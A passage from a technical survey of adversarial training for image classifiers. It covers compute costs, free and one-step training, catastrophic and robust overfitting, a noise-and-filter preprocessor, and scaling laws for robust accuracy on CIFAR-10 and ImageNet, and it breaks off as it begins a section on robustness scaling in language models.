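| Backward pass for the weight update | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 27 |
| Multiple of an ordinary step | 11 | 9 |

With the plain loss of Mądry and colleagues, the leaner count gives 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary step. Actual running times fall between the two estimates. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training against seven-step PGD, 6.9 times as long. The $K+1$ rule predicts 8 times, and the leaner count predicts 5.7.

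Adversarial training takes more computation per step, and robust models often train for longer too. Debenedetti and colleagues compared an older schedule of 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, with a newer one of 400. The newer schedule also keeps a running average of the weights, which doubles the memory needed to store them. If each step takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary one, a 400-epoch run takes 36 times the computation of an ordinary 100-epoch run.

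### The accuracy that early robust models lost

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a robust network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for their ordinary network. The robust network's accuracy was 45.8% under 20-step PGD, whereas an ordinary network that Shafahi and colleagues trained scored 0.00% under the same kind of attack. The robust network did better against weaker attacks, scoring 56.1% against a one-step attack and 50.0% against seven-step PGD, the attack it had trained on.

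Results on other datasets show how much the loss can vary. In the table below, the first two rows come from Mądry and colleagues and the last two from Shafahi and colleagues. All the robust networks were trained against PGD.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Points lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0.4 | 89.3% |
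| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 59.9% | 19.0 | 22.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 64.1% | 11.9 | 36.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the perturbation limits and attacks differ. The MNIST row allows a change of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the ImageNet row allows only 4/255 and its network was trained against two attack steps. Even so, the loss of clean accuracy was almost zero on handwritten digits and large on photographs with many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, the robust network lost nearly a quarter of its clean accuracy.

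### Using one gradient for the attack and the update

Before 2019, most researchers could not run adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues cite a group that trained against a 30-step attack on 128 GPUs, using 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their method, "free" adversarial training, avoids nearly all of the extra computation by using each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the adversarial perturbation.

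1. Take a batch of images, add the current perturbation and run a forward pass.
2. Run one backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, and move the perturbation by the full budget in the direction that raises it. Cut back anything outside the budget.
4. Repeat with the same batch $m$ times, then move to the next batch and keep the last perturbation as the starting point.

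The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total work constant. With $m = 8$, each image still gets eight attack steps before the next batch. The attack is slightly out of date because each step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

On CIFAR-10, free training with each batch repeated eight times ($m=8$) took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The resulting network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten random restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for a network trained against seven-step PGD. Repeating each batch more times made the network more robust, up to a point, but less accurate on unaltered images. With $m=2$, clean accuracy was 91.5% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 33.9%.

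Shafahi and colleagues also trained an ImageNet classifier in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. It had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% against perturbations of up to 2/255. At 4/255, free training no longer matched ordinary PGD training. A network trained against two-step PGD took 3.5 times as long to train but was about 4 points more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Free training needed a larger network, ResNet-152, to close that gap. This took 2.4 times as long to train, which used up most of the time saved.

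### One attack step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had rejected. They suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack never started from the unaltered image.

1. Give each pixel a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient once and move every pixel by 1.25 times the budget (10/255 on CIFAR-10) in the direction that raises the loss.
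3. Cut the change back to the budget, then update the weights on the attacked image.

Each batch needs two forward and two backward passes, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. Wong and colleagues saved more time with techniques from a competition in fast training: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets a network learn in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.

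The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with running times on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for gaming PCs.

| Method | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original settings | 4,966 minutes | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Free, original settings | 674 minutes | 86.0% | 46.3% |
| Seven-step PGD, faster settings | 69 minutes | 82.5% | 50.7% |
| Free, faster settings | 21 minutes | 78.4% | 46.2% |
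| One step from a random start, faster settings | 12 minutes | 83.8% | 46.1% |

The first two rows are for a larger network tested against weaker attacks, so the accuracies are only roughly comparable. Wong and colleagues also measured the shortest time in which each method could reach 45% robust accuracy with the faster settings. Seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes, free training 17.4 and the one-step method 6.3. Most of the saving therefore came from the smaller network and faster settings, which cut the time for PGD training by a factor of about 280. Replacing PGD with the one-step attack cut it by another factor of 2.8. With more time, PGD training still produced the most robust network in the table.

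On ImageNet, with four of the same cards and a budget of 2/255, the one-step method took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached about 43% robust accuracy, but the one-step network was 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

A network trained against a weak attack might fail against a stronger one at test time. Wong and colleagues addressed this concern on MNIST, where a network can be small enough for a computer to prove which images no attack within a given budget can make it misclassify. At a budget of 0.1, the proven robust accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training. Nobody could run such a proof on their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks.

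Free and fast training are no longer used to get the most robust models. Both predate AutoAttack, and the leading CIFAR-10 models are trained against ten-step PGD with far more images. Researchers still use free and fast training when they need a robust model but not the most robust one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses free training to build robust models and then studies how useful they are to attackers. One-step training also remains an active research topic, largely because it is unreliable.

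### Why one-step training can suddenly collapse

Wong and colleagues named the sudden drop of a network's robust accuracy under PGD to zero during training "catastrophic overfitting". When they started the training attack from the unaltered image, the trained network had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was also 0.00% when they used a random start and a step size of twice the perturbation budget.

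The collapse is easy to miss. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that it often happens within a single epoch and leaves clean accuracy intact. Accuracy against the one-step attack rises at the same time and can exceed clean accuracy, so a developer who tests only with the training attack will think the model has improved.

The cause has to do with the shape of the loss. A one-step attack relies on the loss rising at a constant rate all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss is low at the unaltered image, peaks when pixels have moved by 3 brightness levels and is low again at 8. A single step of 8 levels jumps over the peak, so training on the resulting image does nothing to lower the peak. PGD moves 2 levels at a time and finds it. Teymourian and colleagues observed this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, which still resisted one-step attacks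 of 6/255 but often failed against ones of 2/255.

Mądry and colleagues had noticed part of this in 2017. At small perturbation budgets the loss is often nearly linear, so one gradient step finds nearly the same images as PGD. At larger budgets the loss curves, and the network can learn to make it curve more.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training images had to cover the whole range of permitted changes, and that a fixed step from the unaltered image covered only its edge. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this variety is not crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, which makes the straight-line assumption more accurate. The failure with a step of twice the budget fits both explanations, because such a step always ends at the edge and is as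 long as the budget allows. A short step is a better test, and *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that one-step training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse, which favours the explanation based on the size of the change. But Teymourian and colleagues found that varying the step size helped across several datasets, so variety may have some effect of its own.

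A random start is only a partial fix. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) cites evidence that it does not prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, one-step training from a random start reaches 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

The simplest fix is to stop training before robust accuracy falls. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images during training and kept the network from before the drop. In the run whose attacks started from the unaltered image, the saved network had 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because it had not finished learning. Other researchers add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear near each image, which can make the network less accurate. Another option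 is to start each attack from a perturbation stored earlier in training, which takes more memory.

Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the step size as training proceeds. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss before and after the attack step. It gets the second slope almost free, because the weight update already requires a backward pass on the attacked image. If $v$ is the average ratio of the second slope to the first, the longest step for the next batch is

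$$\alpha^{*}=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is a reference step size and $\alpha_{\max}$ is an upper limit, which is also used when $v$ is 1 or more. The fraction is the distance to the peak of a parabola. If a step of 4 levels halves the slope, $v$ is 0.5 and the peak is 8 levels away. If the same step reduces the slope by 80%, the peak is 5 levels away. SORA then draws a random step for each pixel between zero and $\alpha^*$, so the network cannot adapt to a single distance.

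A related measure, the angle between the two gradients, also gives a warning. In one run it began to change around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the one-step attack. That may be enough time to shorten the steps, but a developer who checks only once per epoch would notice too late.

Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse in all their settings without retuning for each dataset. Many earlier fixes need such tuning, which can use up the computation they were meant to save. In the terms of *Green AI*, one-step training reduces the computation per example but can increase the number of experiments. SORA may solve that problem, but the evidence so far comes from its inventors.

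### Robust overfitting, and when to stop training

Training against PGD for too long can gradually make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, usually soon after the first large cut in the learning rate, and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Long training usually harms ordinary networks much less, and developers often train them until they fit the training set almost perfectly.

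This is called robust overfitting. It differs from the collapse of one-step training in that the network still resists PGD on its training images, but less of that resistance carries over to new images. The result fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that a robust classifier needs far more examples than an ordinary one.

Rice and colleagues found that using the network saved at its peak robustness worked better against overfitting than the standard remedies they tried. It also made Mądry and colleagues' original method about as robust as nearly all of the newer variants, including TRADES. Several years of apparent progress in training algorithms may therefore have come from differences in when researchers stopped training.

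Stopping early also saves computation, which is rare for a change that improves robustness. But the developer has to run PGD regularly on images outside the training set to find when robustness peaks. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with a 40-step attack on a subset of the test images. Choosing the stopping point on test images can slightly inflate the final score, and using a separate validation set avoids this. Developers can also reduce the overfitting with more data, which is one reason recent record-setting models use synthetic images.

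### Noise and filtering before adversarial training

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues try to save computation by changing the image before the network receives it. In their June 2026 preprint, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, they add random noise to every pixel value and then smooth the image repeatedly with a bilateral filter. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, nearly six times the attacker's budget of 8. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with a similar colour, which blurs small variations but preserves edges. Their largest network applies the filter 20 times during training and 100 times in use, which adds less than 0.1% to the computation in a forward pass.

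Stalder and colleagues reason that noise and filtering stop different attacks. Noise helps when harmful changes are rare and scattered, because a random shift will probably move the image away from them. Filtering helps when harmful changes are close to the maximum size allowed, because it pulls the image back towards its original state. The argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves unaltered images unchanged, and they acknowledge that real filters don't do this.

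The reported results rank second under AutoAttack and third overall on CIFAR-10, with about 35% of the training FLOPs and 15% of the data used by leading defences.

| Model | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack adapted to randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| WRN-82-12 without the preprocessor | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
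| WRN-82-12 with the preprocessor | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The claims about data and compute are plausible but loosely stated. Fifty million images are 17% of the record model's 300 million, but the preprint's table lists 500 million, apparently because it counts repeated showings of the same image. The network is about half the size of the record model and trained for 30% as many epochs, which implies about 15% of the training FLOPs, so the claim of 35% may understate the saving. The training took about 20 days on eight workstation GPUs, which many university groups could manage. But clean accuracy is 3.6 points below the record model's and 2.9 points below that of the WRN-82-12 without the preprocessor. Stalder and colleagues attribute the latter gap mostly to small differences in training and to the smaller dataset.

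The robustness claim needs more caution. Shafahi and colleagues note that Uesato and others reduced the accuracy of three earlier ImageNet defences to below 1%. Those defences transformed, denoised or randomised the input. Noise makes the gradient differ from one run to the next and filtering distorts it, so an attack that follows the gradient can fail even though harmful changes to the input still exist. Since RobustBench normally excludes models with randomised outputs, the claimed rankings appear to come from the preprint's own comparison with the leaderboard.

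Stalder and colleagues did try adapted attacks, including one that averages the gradient over several draws of the noise to find changes that work for most of them. AutoAttack's version of this attack lowered their best model's score from 74.32% to 73.00%, below the record model's score. The difference was larger on smaller networks. For a WRN-28-10 with a short training run, the preprocessor added 7 points under ordinary AutoAttack but only about 2 under the adapted version. In a network without adversarial training, accuracy was 36.5% under an ordinary attack and 18.9% under one that averaged over the noise, though the second attack also took more steps.

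Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack, TABPDA, for their own preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and attacks an image that has only been filtered, on the assumption that this is the preprocessor's average output. The assumption is doubtful because the noise is added before a nonlinear filter, so the average of many filtered noisy images need not equal the filtered original. The preprocessor still improved robust accuracy under this attack, but much of its advantage at larger budgets disappeared, and they suspect that obstructed gradients explain part of the gain.

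These tests are better than those many failed defences faced, but they are not severe. Stalder and colleagues describe running two of the attacks only on the smaller adversarially trained networks. One was TABPDA, which took ten steps, and the other took 50 steps and averaged over two draws of the noise. Two draws give a poor estimate of the average when the noise is so much larger than the attacker's budget. The saving in computation may be real, since the preprocessor helped under every attack they tried, but the 73.00% figure could fall if someone attacked the largest network with many more noise samples and steps. Their code is public, so other researchers can try this.

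## Scaling studies of image classifiers

Developers keep enlarging language models because extra computation improves them at a predictable rate. Extra computation also makes image classifiers more robust, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase has raised robust accuracy by roughly one to four percentage points. More and better training images have raised it far more, and larger networks and longer training help much more when there are enough images.

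### What raised the CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench lists nearly a hundred CIFAR-10 models, almost all tested at the same perturbation budget, so its table also serves as a history. The main steps in the record, listed below, all used WideResNets or close variants. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width as a multiple of the basic design's width.

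| Year | WideResNet size | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
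| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first jump, from 44% to 53%, came from the TRADES loss, although early stopping later brought the original method to about the same level. Every later step in the table used extra images. The best entry trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images dates from 2024 and scores 58.09%. Better algorithms and larger networks therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2018, and the other 16 or so came with extra images.

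Robust accuracy was also higher with synthetic images when the architecture was held fixed. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% in 2020 with no added images. The same architecture reached 64.20% in 2021 with 1 million synthetic images, 66.10% later that year with 100 million, and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator. Training settings also changed between these models, so the images may not account for the whole 13.6-point gain. But a 2022 entry with a new training method and no added images reached only 57.61%.

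Increasing network size helped more when there were more training images. With that 2022 method, going from a WideResNet-34-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added 1.4 points. A similar increase in size, from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16, added 2.7 points with 100 million synthetic images.

### Why synthetic images help

The recent synthetic images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. It is surprising that these images help so much, since the generators were trained on CIFAR-10's own training photographs. They probably help because a network that no longer trains on the same 50,000 photographs thousands of times is less prone to the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described.

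In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of photographs and synthetic images for 1,000 epochs each. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% with photographs alone to 94.4% with synthetic images alone, and robust accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.6%. The most robust mixture, at 73.8%, was 90% synthetic. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so a WideResNet would probably gain less from synthetic images.

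Extra images also seem to weaken the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images and raised the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected, but robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. This is consistent with Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that limited data causes part of the trade-off.

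In the same study, Wu and colleagues trained a larger transformer for 10,000 epochs and report 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% under AutoAttack, the highest published claim for robust accuracy on that dataset in these sources. They report a 3.9-point improvement over the 2023 record of 71.07%, but the margin over the 2024 record of 73.71% is 1.3 points. RobustBench's April 2026 table does not include the model, so the 2024 record still stands on the public leaderboard.

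Longer training accounted for most of that result. The larger transformer had reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, so five times the computation added 2.8 points. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer three times as long, it gained 1.2 points, from 71.31% to 72.52%.

### A power law with an exponent of 0.01

Debenedetti and colleagues asked how much longer extra compute could keep raising the record. They trained 320 models, one for each combination of four WideResNet sizes, two loss functions, two activation functions, five settings for the number of attack steps, two training schedules, and the presence or absence of 1 million synthetic images. Training took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

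They sorted the runs by training compute into 19 groups, kept the most robust model in each and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, apparently in trillions of FLOPs. With that unit, the formula gives 61% for the largest runs, which took about $5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. This is close to the best measured result, 60.14%. If $C$ were in single FLOPs, the formula would give 80%.

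Multiplying compute by ten multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a model with 60% robust accuracy would rise to about 61.4%. The electricity bill scales with compute with an exponent of 0.95, so it would rise almost ninefold.

If the formula held indefinitely, going from 60.14% to the 2023 record of 71.07% would take

$$\left(\frac{71.07}{60.14}\right)^{1/0.01} \approx 18 \text{ million}$$

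times as much compute. That number is very unreliable, because Debenedetti and colleagues give the exponent to only two decimal places. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 68,000, and one of 0.005 would raise it to about 300 trillion.

The record of 71.07% already existed when the study came out, and nobody had used millions of times more compute to reach it. The model that preceded it, by Wang and colleagues, scored 70.69%. It had the same architecture as the study's largest network, but it trained for five times as many epochs and used 50 million synthetic images from a better generator instead of 1 million. On the fitted curve, five times the compute adds about one point, but Wang and colleagues' model scored more than ten points higher.

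The formula therefore describes what happens when a developer applies more compute to a fixed set of methods and data. In these experiments the extra compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and longer schedules, with at most 1 million added images. It improved robustness only slightly, which is good evidence that compute alone achieves little. But the fit does not account for better data and covers only about two orders of magnitude of compute, so it is a poor forecast of future records.

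Their own analysis of the 320 models also suggested that data matters. They trained a statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings, and the most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. The model predicted well on held-out combinations of settings, but this test was fairly easy because each combination was similar to some of those used for fitting.

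Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a model for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. They rebuilt the training code from the papers and the released programs, checked it repeatedly and never found the cause. They suspect that the published methods depend on small details of the training setup, but say an exact reproduction may still be possible. By their own formula, closing a gap of that size would take about 375 times the compute, so an unidentified detail made more difference than the whole range of compute they tested. They also trained each configuration only once and give no confidence intervals, so small differences between their models mean little.

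### A scaling law that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues included the quantity and quality of the training images in the formula. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and showed each network nearly every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings that produced images of different quality. The study took 238 training runs and more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs in total.

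They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. One generator had an FID of 35.54 when it produced each image in 5 steps and 1.82 when it took 20. The best generator reached 1.65.

Their main formula, slightly rearranged, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

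Here $L$ is the loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a minimum loss that better images can lower but a larger network or dataset cannot. The fitted exponents are $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$, and the constants are $E = 0.48$, $A = 6.69$ and $B = 9.89$. For image quality, $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$.

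The 2024 record model is a useful check, because it was larger than any network used in the fit. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives

- 0.059 for the limited size of the network,
- 0.075 for the limited number of images,
- 0.561 for the floor.

The total loss is 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with the linear formula $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives 73.6%. The model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, so the model did slightly better than predicted.

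About four-fifths of the predicted loss is the floor, so scaling can remove at most about a fifth of it. Ten times the compute, with the increase divided evenly between parameters and images, would shrink the first two terms by about a quarter and raise robust accuracy by 2.4 points. The next tenfold increase would add 1.8 points.

The formula implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for their training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, so they could train on more than three times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' network, and needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. In another run, they matched the old record with 20% less training compute.

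The best way to split compute between network size and dataset size depends on image quality. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found for language models. With images from the worst generator, most of any extra compute should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little. The optimum is fairly flat, so halving the network and training it for longer takes only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who expects to classify many images would usually accept that, because the smaller network takes less compute to run.

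Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million synthetic images, using each image once and no real photographs. It had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy, more than Wang and colleagues had achieved with a mixture of real and synthetic images.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the loss would fall to $E = 0.48$, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With unlimited parameters and unlimited images from the best generator in the study, the loss would fall only to 0.561 and robust accuracy would reach about 84%, about ten points above the current record.

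The 90% figure is uncertain. A second formula, which fits the worst images better, gives a minimum loss of 0.52, corresponding to a maximum robust accuracy of about 87%. Converting loss to accuracy also requires extrapolation, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their straight line to models with much lower robust accuracy.

They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with perfect images. 25,000 H100 chips would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. It is also about 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs of Grok 4, the largest published estimate for any training run. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would cost roughly $1 trillion. Under the main formula, the best use of the budget would be a network with nearly 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion images, each only 32 pixels wide. Its robust accuracy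 would be about 89%, just short of the target.

These numbers are not a reliable cost forecast. Near the ceiling, each further point takes an enormous amount of compute, so a small error in the fitted values changes the estimate by orders of magnitude. The estimate is still a convincing argument against relying on current methods and waiting for cheaper chips.

### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% might only mean the formula is wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked version of each image, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the original. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

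People did much worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that participants would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, since the model had, and so estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. This implies that the average participant recognised about 64% of the images the model had misclassified, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one labeller did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid because the attack had changed what they seemed to show. Some were too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers saw the same wrong object as the network. In one example, a picture of a horse looked like a dog after the attack.

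Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and average human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The model is therefore closer to human performance than the leaderboard indicates, but it still trails by 17 points.

This finding complicates the argument of Yang and colleagues, who showed that CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. They compared only photographs in the dataset. If a change within the budget can turn a recognisable horse into a recognisable dog, a classifier that still answers "horse" is wrong, even though it counts as robust under the benchmark's definition.

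The human test has weaknesses. All three participants were members of the research team, so they knew the study's purpose and may have expected the attacks to work on people. They also saw each attacked image before the original, which could have made the original easier to recognise and the difference look larger. Testing independent participants with the images in random order would give a much better estimate.

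The figure of 90.46% is an upper bound on human accuracy for this set of images, because it counts no mistakes on 7,371 images that nobody in the study labelled. It also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so a different network would produce a different set of images and a different human score. The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling could therefore be partly a coincidence.

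The existence of invalid images is more certain than their exact number, since anyone can look at the published examples. These images may also interfere with training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used during training can produce them too, so the network then learns from pictures with the wrong label. They suggest removing invalid images from both training and testing, but did not test whether this improves robustness.

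### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Extra images also help on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes. RobustBench's table lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 30.03% robust accuracy with no added images, 34.64% with 1 million synthetic images and 42.67% with 50 million. The gain of 12.6 points is close to the 13.6 points on CIFAR-10, but the starting accuracy is much lower. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% with their larger transformer.

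Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 can improve a good deal without much loss of robustness. A system called MixedNUTS combines an ordinary network with a robust one and needs no further training. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, compared with 75.22% for the best single network, and its accuracy under the strongest known attacks is 41.80%, compared with 42.66%. The drawback is that every image has to pass through both networks.

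ImageNet is a more realistic test, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes, but there is less evidence on scaling. Debenedetti and colleagues considered their experiment impractical on ImageNet. One of their longest CIFAR-10 runs took more than 16 days on four GPUs, and a standard ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Bartoldson and colleagues also left ImageNet to future work.

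*VanillaBench* covers 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. They average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. By mid-2024, the best models had just under 60% robust accuracy.

The average ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* is 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary network of the same architecture. The gap is 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 models have an exact match, while many CIFAR models had to be compared with a related architecture.

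The individual ImageNet gaps vary widely. One robust model is 20.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and another is 0.4 points more accurate. The second result doesn't show that the model became robust without losing accuracy, because the ordinary networks used their original training recipes, and later recipes can improve a network for reasons unrelated to robustness. The ten most robust models average 77.9% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model of any design.

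Singh, Croce and Hein found that larger networks generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues report that the leading ImageNet models are mostly transformers, which they attribute to the larger supply of training images. These comparisons between finished models suggest that larger networks are more robust, but they do not measure how much robustness a given amount of compute would provide.

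### Scale without adversarial training

The studies discussed so far concern networks trained specifically to resist attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 existing vision models, most without such training. The models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes that required no access to the model: colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and similar damage, and drawings or other artistic versions of the same object.

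Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. Considered separately, ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models also tend to have more training data. A formula that includes both is

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

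For a model of fixed size, ten times the data is then worth less than half a point.

The small coefficient for data does not necessarily contradict the CIFAR-10 results, where added images mattered so much. The CIFAR-10 researchers added images of known quality to an otherwise similar training process, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues compared finished models that differ in architecture, training method and data quality. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against DINOv2-G, which Meta trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did nearly as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with the same architecture from one family, CLIP, those with more training data were almost always more robust. The small coefficient therefore probably reflects large differences in data quality, and is weak evidence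 that quantity does not matter.

None of the attacks used gradients, so a low success rate does not imply resistance to PGD or AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that their trends may not hold for gradient-based attacks. Their results are more relevant to the crude methods that real attackers have used, such as masking or blurring an image.

They also trained three copies of an older network, ResNet50, on images with geometric patterns. The networks learned to ignore patterns with unfamiliar shapes, sizes and angles, but not patterns in unfamiliar colours. Six people who labelled images with the most harmful pattern stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength. At the greatest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

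## Scaling studies of language models

More compute helps both attackers of language models, who can search for longer, and defenders, who can train larger models or do more adversarial training. In experiments so far, doubling compute helps attackers more than it helps the defender of any single model, although larger models narrow the gap. Relative to ordinary training, adversarial training takes far less compute for a language model than for an image classifier. Its main weakness is that it protects a model mostly against attacks like those it was trained on.

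Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the main public study of this question. They used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a newer and stronger family. They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training on 20,000 examples of one task. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

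Classifiers avoid the problem of judging whether an answer is harmful, because each input has one correct label. They also allow a fair comparison across a wide range of sizes, since even the smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy. The six classification tasks were:

- deciding whether an email is spam,
- deciding whether a film review is positive,
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant,
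- choosing the more harmless of two such conversations,
- checking whether two passwords match,
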